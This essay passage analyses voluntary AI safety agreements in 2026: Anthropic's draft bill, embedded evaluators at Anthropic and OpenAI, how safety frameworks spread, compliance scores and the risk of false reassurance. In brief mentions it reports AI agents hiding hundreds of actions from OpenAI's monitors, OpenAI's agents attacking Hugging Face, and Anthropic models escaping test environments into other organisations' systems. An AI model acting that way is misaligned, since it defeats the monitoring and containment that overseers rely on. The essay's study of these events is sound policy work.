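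The industry's lobbying is hard to reconcile with a plan to use regulation to shut out competitors, because companies with such a plan would have had little reason to fight regulation. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and several other business groups opposed SB 53. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the most aggressive supporters of the ten-year ban on state laws, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The Business Software Alliance opposed SB 53 and then supported the House draft, which had tougher audits but would have frozen state laws. The group apparently preferred a single set of national rules, even if they were somewhat stricter.

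Anthropic's own draft bill is the best evidence for the charge of weakness. The company shared it privately with members of Congress in October 2026, a month before Amodei's essay. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would require risk tests, safety plans, incident reports and regular outside reviews. Companies could pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the Commerce Department would still have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and that no other federal agency could act. The bill would also override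 state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California law, where they describe the risks that a company must assess and disclose. Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government can intervene. A high threshold does less harm in a disclosure law, because companies can still be asked to look for early signs of danger. If officials can block a model only when harm on that scale is also imminent, they could be left with almost no time to act. Voluntary practice can therefore provide a law's terms without determining how strict the law will be.

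The draft was an early version, and it did include some real duties. Baker Botts reports that the framework behind it would cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, even if they earn little. That would close SB 53's gap for well-funded laboratories that have no products to sell.

Weak rules are a more serious safety problem than expensive ones. Expensive rules might hurt customers by keeping new competitors out, but in most of the racing models, fewer competitors means less risk. Weak rules leave the danger unchanged and may make it look as though it has been dealt with. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project make this complaint even about Amodei's five principles. They argue that nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous an AI model will become, so approving models one by one could give official endorsement to risky development.

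Members do not always get the law they want. California passed SB 53 over the objections of the main technology trade groups, the U.S. Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws almost unanimously, and Meta is still bound by the AI Act even though it refused to sign the code. But SB 1047 and New York's original ban on risky releases, which would have restrained developers most, both failed.

Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says that the October draft is the only federal bill the company has supported, and that it lacked the sensible measures the essay describes. He proposes that someone write the strong bill that Amodei outlines, so that Anthropic has to publicly support or oppose it.

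## Whether members' example shows others that safeguards are workable

Companies sometimes copy one another's safeguards even when no law requires it. A developer may resist a new safeguard because nobody knows how much it would slow the work or whether it would catch anything. If a member of an agreement tries the safeguard and reports the results, its rivals learn both without testing it themselves, and they can no longer refuse on the grounds that it can't be done.

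A member's example can win over a developer that is unsure how burdensome a safeguard is, but not one that already knows the burden is more than it will accept. Suppose a developer would accept outside inspections that delay each model by up to four weeks, but thinks delays of one week and ten weeks are equally likely. It expects an average delay of 5.5 weeks, so it refuses. If a member then tries the inspections and is delayed by only a week, the developer should change its mind. If the member is delayed by ten weeks, the developer has more reason to refuse than before. Neither result would matter to a developer that won't accept a delay of more than two days.

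### The race to the top

Amodei says he helped to found Anthropic partly because he expected its example to spread, an effect he calls the "race to the top". In his November essay, he describes several ways this can happen. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract good recruits, which pushes rivals to adopt similar practices, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He stresses that "race to the top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

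He also admits to "a real tension", because the leading company can more easily get others to follow its example but also speeds up the field. In a footnote he adds that a company further back can still set an example, though a less powerful one.

So the example reduces risk only if it does more good than the acceleration does harm, and nobody has measured either effect. If Anthropic's position at the front raised the industry's total hazard by 20 per cent (an invented figure), the safeguards that rivals copied would have to cut that higher total by more than a sixth to reduce risk overall.

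In December, Mowshowitz argued on thezvi that this is a bad bargain because Anthropic's progress makes its rivals race on capability as well as safety. He considers even Anthropic's own safety standard woefully inadequate. He also sees less reason for Anthropic to stay in front, since a company can set an example from second place too. He has a smaller doubt about the evidence from recruits. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to fit in, and rivals may then overestimate how much recruits care about those practices.

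### What evaluators can see at Anthropic

Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators is the best recent test of Amodei's argument, because no rival had yet made one. Amodei made the promise on 12 September 2026, and Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day.

The companies then had to settle what the evaluators could see and publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke days later of "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

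Both companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The worry about security has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover.

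METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Many employees probably can't see customer data or legal advice either, so those exclusions may not limit METR much. Excluding the architecture matters more, because some designs could make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow.

Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic named its first evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, six days after the pledge. It wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

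Accenture's independence is doubtful. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, evaluators argue that they should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though it accepts free use of developers' models.

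### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI took longer to let its evaluators in. It named four assessors on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* on his blog, thezvi.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; free contact only with pre-approved staff |
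| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | One run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Unlike most employees, the assessors lose access after six weeks and cannot read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may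 disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

Amodei had proposed that evaluators check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. None of OpenAI's four assessors has that job, which is the largest gap in their assignments.

OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September phrase "just an awkward overpromise". Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such access worked in practice. The published terms support him on this point, though as a fired employee he may hold a grudge. Mowshowitz also thinks the programme falls well short of the promise, but he is glad OpenAI chose credible partners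 for useful work.

### Whether OpenAI was copying Anthropic

Altman's promise is hard to explain without Amodei's, because it came on the same day and offered the same unusual level of access. The programme OpenAI actually set up is much weaker evidence of imitation, since several other causes could have produced it.

OpenAI was already working with outside evaluators. In May 2026 it published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. From 21 July to 11 August, it let one researcher each from the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research attack its system for monitoring its own agents. They found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since repaired every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers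 have not verified this.

In that pilot, two people found serious faults in three weeks, which is good evidence that outside access works. The pilot may also have been an earlier case of imitation, since METR had published the results of a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. But METR took part in both, so OpenAI could have gotten the idea from METR rather than from Anthropic's example.

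OpenAI was also under pressure from outside the industry. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in the week of the November announcement, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Short engagements with limited access would satisfy the Accord's loose clause on external assessment. Anthropic's example therefore probably explains the promise better than it explains what OpenAI delivered.

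The rules on publication show how hard it is to separate these causes. In the summer pilot, the evaluators could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. By November, Apollo could explain how redactions affected its conclusions, a month after Anthropic had given METR a similar right. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but shortly before Anthropic's announcement it had told Reuters that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. More than 200 researchers had also signed the evaluators' letter, which demanded independent control of findings.

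A better test would be a developer that had suffered no public accident and gave evaluators more access than the Accord requires. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have signed the Accord, but only Anthropic and OpenAI are known to have promised evaluators employee-like access.

### How safety frameworks spread

Published safety frameworks have a longer history and have spread much further. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 as the first of its kind and says other leading companies followed. The table shows the order of adoption alongside other events that might explain it. The February 2025 figure is the number of companies METR named in a list published that month.

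| Date | Companies with a framework | Newcomers | Possible causes besides example |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | Anthropic | – |
| December 2023 | 2 | OpenAI | METR's public support for such policies |
| May 2024 | At least 3 | Google DeepMind | The Seoul summit, held days later |
| February 2025 | At least 8 | Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | The Seoul promise to publish a framework before the next summit |
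| 2026 | Not a useful count | – | California's law, which requires large developers to publish one |

OpenAI's framework is the best evidence of direct imitation, because OpenAI published it within three months of Anthropic's and before any joint agreement required one. Google DeepMind may have published its framework to prepare for the Seoul summit. The five companies that followed in 2025 had all promised at Seoul to publish a framework by a deadline, which is enough to explain why they did.

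Other developers' example may still have influenced those five indirectly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already produced the kind of document that the Seoul commitments asked companies for, and governments would have found it harder to ask for something no company had tried. On this account, a few developers showed that frameworks were workable, and the agreement then led the rest to adopt them.

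All eight companies on METR's list had joined the Seoul commitments, so the list includes no outsider that adopted a framework simply because its rivals had. This is weak evidence because the list may be incomplete, but it suggests that setting an example works better alongside an agreement than in place of one.

Companies can also learn from the first company to make a promise that it is hard to keep. In 2023, Anthropic committed to defining its fourth level of dangerous capability, including early warning tests, before it trained models at the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, its policy gave only broad thresholds for the fourth level. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. A rival watching this might reasonably conclude that it should promise less.

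### The pauses of 2026

Since the summer of 2026, it has been harder for a developer to claim that no leading company could stop frontier work and survive. OpenAI paused frontier training in August and evidently resumed it, because it paused again in September. Anthropic interrupted some of its own work and reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had restarted outside cyber evaluations, with new rules for the partners who run them.

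These episodes show that a leading company can stop dangerous work for a short time and start again. Sales data up to October show no clear commercial harm, although it is too early to be sure. Other developers can learn much less from the pauses about whether they could afford to stop for a year. The companies also judged for themselves when to resume, so a rival could not tell whether the danger had passed.

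The pauses also did not demonstrate pacing, which for Amodei includes having outside evaluators confirm that a company has taken adequate time over safety. A company could be willing to stop after an accident and still race the rest of the time.

There is little sign that the companies paused because of each other's example. OpenAI acted after its own systems had misbehaved. Anthropic's models had also reached the open internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems, so Anthropic had its own reasons to stop. Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If a developer with no such accident paused because a rival had one, that would be much better evidence that restraint can spread by example.

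### Whether only cheap safeguards spread

The record so far fits the objection that companies copy only safeguards that demand little of them. A framework is easy to write, and each company chooses its own thresholds. Meta published one but refused to sign the stricter European code five months later, though the burden may not have been its only reason. Anthropic has dropped its demanding promise to hold back unsafe models whatever competitors did, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make some precautions depend on what their rivals do.

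OpenAI matched the promise of embedded evaluators within a day, but has so far matched only part of the access. Mowshowitz wrote on thezvi in December that the commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company. He thinks even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying. This is what one would expect from the example of the inspections, since trying a safeguard shows how burdensome it is but doesn't remove the burden.

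OpenAI now uses extra computing power for monitoring. If rivals that have not had a similar accident accept the same expense, that would be some evidence against the objection, because it would show that costly safeguards can spread too.

Even if only the easier safeguards spread, supporters of embedded evaluators have a good argument that accepting evaluators, which is fairly easy, could make it possible for developers to agree to slow down, which is much harder. Amodei calls outside access of this kind "the key step for *verifiability*" of any promise about pace, and Anthropic's own conditional pledge to slow down would mean little without it.

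For this to work, evaluators must be willing to report bad news about a company that can end their access. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access they eventually got. But they said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Evaluators who hope other companies will invite them in have a reason to soften their criticism of the first companies that do.

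Evaluators must also have the right task. METR's role at Anthropic comes close, since METR can publish findings about the company's practices, while OpenAI's assessors would need a new assignment. That change might be easier to negotiate than full employee-like access. An evaluator who only had to confirm how much computing power a company uses for capability research would not need to know its models' architecture or most of its other secrets.

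## Whether partial agreements give false reassurance

Few of the companies that have made safety promises since 2023 have let evaluators inside, so the public has mostly had to judge them by what they publish. Critics say this makes a signed agreement worse than useless, because people relax when they should be pressing for a law. The critics are right only if members break their promises, voters and legislators still believe the danger is under control, and this belief delays stronger action. There is good evidence of broken promises, some evidence that promises can weaken demand for laws, and very little evidence on whether promises have delayed AI laws.

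### How well members have kept their word

The most thorough check covers the White House commitments of 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses outside testers. They answered these for each of the 16 companies that had signed, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 per cent of them, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

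The 16 companies averaged just over 50 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. These six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. The other ten averaged about 40 per cent, and Apple came last with 13.

Some of the lowest marks were for promises that matter a lot for safety. Eleven companies showed no evidence of protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. But every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to promote them.

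These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft, so a zero may mean only that it disclosed nothing. Other scores are too high. Half of the companies made no models that produce audio or images, yet they could get full marks for labelling such material. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

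The original wording also left a large gap because it covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A company whose next model was slightly behind the frontier had no obligations for that model. The September 2023 version closed this gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best one.

The Seoul commitments included a publicly checkable promise to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. When the deadline came, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the sixteen original signatories had missed at least one part of what they promised, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. This test is strict, since it counts Meta and xAI as falling short even though both had published something.

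A simpler measure is whether a company has published a framework at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had done so by that December, ten of them among the original sixteen. The six missing are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. More than a third of the original members had apparently not kept the easiest promise ten months after it fell due. Several of the six are far from the frontier, so the lapse is less dangerous than it might appear from the count alone.

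### Members and outsiders on the same scale

Neither check covers outsiders, because they made no promises to break. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does allow a comparison between outsiders and participants. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral last with 0.33.

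The table averages the Future of Life Institute's scores by membership of three agreements. xAI counts as a member of the European code because it signed the safety chapter.

| Agreement | Members' average | Outsiders' average | Members that scored below an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 2.07 (four companies) | 0.64 (five) | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 1.45 (seven) | 0.67 (two) | Mistral, xAI |
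| EU code of practice, 2025 | 1.59 (five) | 0.89 (four) | Mistral, xAI |

Members score roughly two to three times as high as outsiders, but joining may not be the cause. Careful companies are probably more likely to join, and the experts gave credit for frameworks and disclosure, which members promise. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, so the experts also had less information about them. Mistral said the index did not suit how it develops its models, which anyone can download.

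Changes in grades over time are a slightly better test, and members did not do better on it. Between the December 2025 edition and this one, grades fell for OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), three of which belong to the Seoul agreement. Only Meta, the best-known holdout from the European code, improved. But six months is a short period, and most of these changes were small.

Signing the Seoul commitments is not a reliable sign that a developer is careful. Anthropic and xAI both signed, but only Anthropic is careful. Z.ai also signed, and the Future of Life Institute found that two years after the summit it had still not published the safety framework it had promised.

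The leading companies have a better record, partly because they have changed what they promise. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. A compliance audit can miss these changes if it checks companies only against their current promises.

### What voluntary steps do to demand for laws

Americans don't appear to have been reassured so far. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June 2026 poll, respondents preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) polled 1,690 adults the same month and found that only 9 per cent thought the rules AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public.

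Three years of voluntary agreements had clearly not persuaded most people to leave safety to the companies. But telling a pollster that a law would be better takes little effort. An agreement could leave that preference unchanged and still make people less likely to write to a senator or change their vote.

The best experimental evidence comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz tested whether firms can head off strict laws by restraining themselves a little. They told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes and measured their support for stricter rules. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much tougher regulation. The effect on activists and officials is more worrying, because they might be expected to recognise a weak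 programme.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In their 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues had reported the effect only when nearly all companies took part. If the same holds for AI, a partial agreement should reassure people less than a complete one, since each absent company is a reminder that the problem remains.

This protection fails if people don't know who is absent. After the White House Accord, Zuckerberg posted that "the leaders of every major American lab" had committed to controls and audits, and that this should give people more confidence (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer were missing from the Accord. Someone who read only the post could easily think the whole industry had agreed, which is the case where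 the experiments found the largest effect.

The closest studies of AI measure which rules people want, not whether an industry promise changes their minds. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries judged sets of rules with varying features. On average they preferred government authority to private authority, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference. A voluntary agreement may therefore meet less resistance in those three countries.

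Agreements could also reduce demand for laws by making people trust the companies more. The evidence conflicts. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the industry were less supportive of regulation in most of its statistical models, though the result depended on whether the model included perceived risk. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link. Both studies are correlational, so neither shows what would happen if an agreement raised trust.

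### When a weaker demand for law does harm

Reassurance is false only when people believe the danger has fallen further than it has. If a voluntary step by companies has removed half of a danger, a law has less left to prevent, and people can reasonably want it less.

Even false reassurance does not make an agreement harmful overall if the agreement also reduces risk directly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent with neither an agreement nor a law, R per cent with an agreement alone, and 4 per cent with a law, whether or not there is also an agreement. Without the agreement, the law has a probability p of passing. The agreement lowers that probability by Δ, and it raises the overall risk when

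Δ > (10 − R)(1 − p) / (R − 4).

If the law has an even chance of passing and the agreement alone would reduce the risk to 8 per cent, the agreement does harm only if it pushes the law's chance below 25 per cent. If the agreement would reduce the risk only to 9.5 per cent, it does harm once it lowers the law's chance by about five percentage points. Weak agreements are therefore the greater concern, because a small loss of political pressure outweighs their benefit.

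If a law is unlikely anyway, a weak agreement can still slightly reduce the expected risk, even if it stops the law from passing. With a 5 per cent chance of a law, the expected risk is 9.7 per cent without an agreement and 9.5 per cent with a weak agreement that removes that chance entirely.

### The Accord as a test

The Accord resembles this last case. It commits the companies to little, and a strong federal law was unlikely when they signed. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the administration had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping legislation. But it had taken one step towards government oversight in June, when the president ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the Accord as an apparent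 move in the other direction.

The Accord has no penalties and names no enforcer. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out that companies also don't have to publish their audit results. Even an honest and damning audit might therefore never reach the public.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States criticises the Accord's wording. By law, the committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the Accord, the companies say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, a statement nobody can prove false.

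This criticism is fair but slightly overstated. The text, as quoted by The Western Journal, also says that the companies "are committed to doing this". The deadlines officials added in December also help, because outsiders can find out whether a company has hired an auditor by the end of the month, even if they never learn what the auditor finds.

Congress did not treat the matter as settled, but it did not act either. *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary on the Accord, reports that Speaker Johnson described it as voluntary and that Senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster". Two months after the signing, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act still had no agreed text. Disputes over state laws had already stopped earlier federal proposals, so the Accord may not explain the delay.

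PYMNTS notes that bank regulators, who have powers of their own, had begun to act on the cyber risks of frontier AI months earlier, and that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show their plans for defending themselves. Amodei, who signed the Accord, published his outline for a binding law two months later. Efforts to regulate AI do not appear to have stalled in the autumn of 2026, although legislators might have moved faster if the companies had signed nothing.

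### Enforcing a promise through consumer law

A voluntary promise can have legal force if the company misleads people about it. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The commission has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including policies that no law required. By the same reasoning, it could act against a developer that advertised an independent audit and never had one.

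The commission was already investigating AI developers when the companies signed the Accord. Baker Botts reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is looking into possible unfair or deceptive practices and expects the inquiry to compel testimony from executives. The commentary *Incumbent Advantage* says the investigators are interested in disclosure and containment practices connected with a series of AI agent incidents. The investigation is therefore not an attempt to enforce the Accord, although the commission could use the same power to do so.

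That power has several weaknesses as a way to enforce safety promises:

- The commission would have to show that a claim was misleading, which is hard when the company said only what it believed companies should do.
- The law protects consumers who might rely on the claim. Hugging Face suffered an attack by OpenAI's agents whether or not it had believed anything OpenAI said about safety.
- The commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company breaks that order.

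Enforcement could also encourage vagueness, because a company that may be held to each specific promise has reason to make fewer of them. An outsider that promised nothing has no promise to break. The commission can still act against such an outsider for unfair practices, but it must then show substantial harm, or likely harm, that consumers could not reasonably avoid.

Outside evaluation may suffer as well. The investigators also plan to compel testimony from METR, according to *Incumbent Advantage*. A developer that expects an evaluator's testimony to be used in a government case may decide to show the evaluator less.

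### Promises as a standard for critics

Defenders of voluntary agreements can point to the compliance studies, which are possible only because companies made commitments. Wang and colleagues could score OpenAI against its White House commitments, but not DeepSeek, which had made none. The six missing safety frameworks are embarrassing only because the companies promised to publish them. When the leading developers loosened their pledges, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) could report a retreat because those developers had made pledges in the first place. In California, patchy voluntary reporting even became an argument for SB 53.

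Critics can also set their own standards, as the Future of Life Institute did when its experts gave DeepSeek an F. A company that makes a promise, however, has accepted the standard itself. Mistral could dismiss the institute's index as unsuitable for a developer of open models, but it cannot as easily dismiss the framework it agreed at Seoul to publish.

This works only if the promise is specific and somebody checks it soon. Wang and colleagues published their scores two years after the first companies signed, when the models they had examined were out of date. They recommend that future commitments state what would count as meeting them, fit the kind of company that makes them, and require a public account of what each company did, perhaps after six months. The Accord's December deadlines improve on the first point, but nothing has changed on the last, since the companies can still keep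 their audits private.

Promises may inform specialists and reassure everyone else. When a company deletes a sentence from its safety framework, a researcher who reads these documents will notice, but a voter who saw the signing on television may never hear about it.

### Evidence that could settle the question

An experiment on the Accord could follow the design of Malhotra and colleagues. Researchers would describe the Accord to one group, describe it to a second group with a list of the absent companies and missing penalties, and tell a control group nothing. They would then ask how dangerous people think AI is and whether they would act to support a law, such as by contacting a representative. If the plain description lowers both perceived danger and willingness to act, and the fuller one does not, the critics are right that agreements reassure people and right about the reason.

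Testing the defenders' claim that promises give critics a useful standard would require a different comparison. Some participants would read that a company broke its safety promise, and others that a company did the same thing without having promised anything. If the defenders are right, the first group should want a law more. Congressional staff would be especially good subjects, because they have more influence over bills than most voters and the environmental experiments suggest that knowing the issue does little to protect people from false reassurance.

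Events in Congress in 2027 will also provide evidence on whether the Accord delays legislation or helps it. Opponents of the FRONTIER Act may argue that legislators should wait to see how the Accord works, which is the delay that critics predict. If a company misses one of the Accord's January deadlines and the bill's supporters cite the failure in a hearing, the Accord will have helped the case for a law. The worst outcome for the defenders would be a missed deadline that nobody outside the company could detect.

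## Whether joining lends legitimacy to the race

Some critics would object to a safety agreement even if every member kept it and it misled nobody. They think careful companies do harm by making the race to build superhuman AI look respectable. Their case has four steps:

1. When developers that warn of catastrophe go on building, other people conclude that building is acceptable.
2. The good name of these developers brings talent, money and political protection to the whole field, careless companies included.
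3. Once these developers agree on rules, public debate moves from whether anyone should build such systems to who should build them.
4. More dangerous work therefore goes ahead, and the extra danger may exceed what the agreement's precautions remove.

Different critics defend different steps, and some of them want agreements on pace.

### What the critics argue

MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic knowledge. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

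Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries a fuller text of Coxon's statement, in which he addresses a question people often ask: why developers keep building if they believe their own warnings. He answers that many people at OpenAI have not really absorbed the danger. People at Anthropic have, he says, but they trust nobody else to act responsibly and conclude that they must build AI themselves. Someone who doesn't know that reasoning could easily take the continued building as a sign that the warnings are exaggerated, which is the first step of the argument.

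Mowshowitz complains on thezvi that Anthropic races to superintelligence "in order to also race to the top." His complaint supports the conclusion without relying on legitimacy, because rivals that were losing sales would speed up even if everyone thought Anthropic was reckless.

There is little evidence for the second step. Coxon joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, and then worked on making models more capable. So a reputation for safety can attract people to risky work. But Coxon came from OpenAI, so the move didn't add anyone to the field.

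In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic then raised a record sum. Nobody knows how much of it came from investors who liked the company's caution rather than its revenue.

Anthropic's caution has brought it more suspicion than political protection. White House officials have called its warnings exaggerated and a way of slowing rivals, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. The industry as a whole may have gained more protection from the Accord, which gave Trump a safety measure to announce on the same day that he promised never to "stifle" AI.

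The leaders' statements partly support the third step. Amodei writes that he came to see the question as "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". Altman said in September that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'" (Hindustan Times, *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*).

Karpf objects that governments should set the pace of AI development, and he doubts that evaluators invited in by a company can restrain that company. Banks tolerate supervisors on their premises because the law requires it. He predicts that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, which addresses part of his worry but not the gap in salaries.

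The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, wants to reopen the question of whether to build superintelligence at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable and that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align superhuman systems. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those above 10^22, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. The ban would start at a tenth of the computing power that generally triggers the EU's stricter duties, and a hundredth of California's threshold. An agreement on audits and board committees does not bring such a ban closer if it persuades people that building can safely continue.

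So far, safety agreements do not seem to have ended the debate over whether to build superintelligence. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to outlaw superintelligence in September 2026, the same month as the call for pacing and the Accord.

Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth depends on how much the agreement achieves. Suppose members produce 60 per cent of the hazard and an agreement cuts their part by a quarter. Total hazard falls by 15 per cent, and the added legitimacy would have to increase risky activity everywhere by about 18 per cent to cancel the gain. If the agreement cuts the members' hazard by only 2 per cent, an increase of about 1.2 per cent would cancel it. These figures are invented, but they suggest that critics should worry most about weak agreements that get a lot of publicity.

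### What participants contribute

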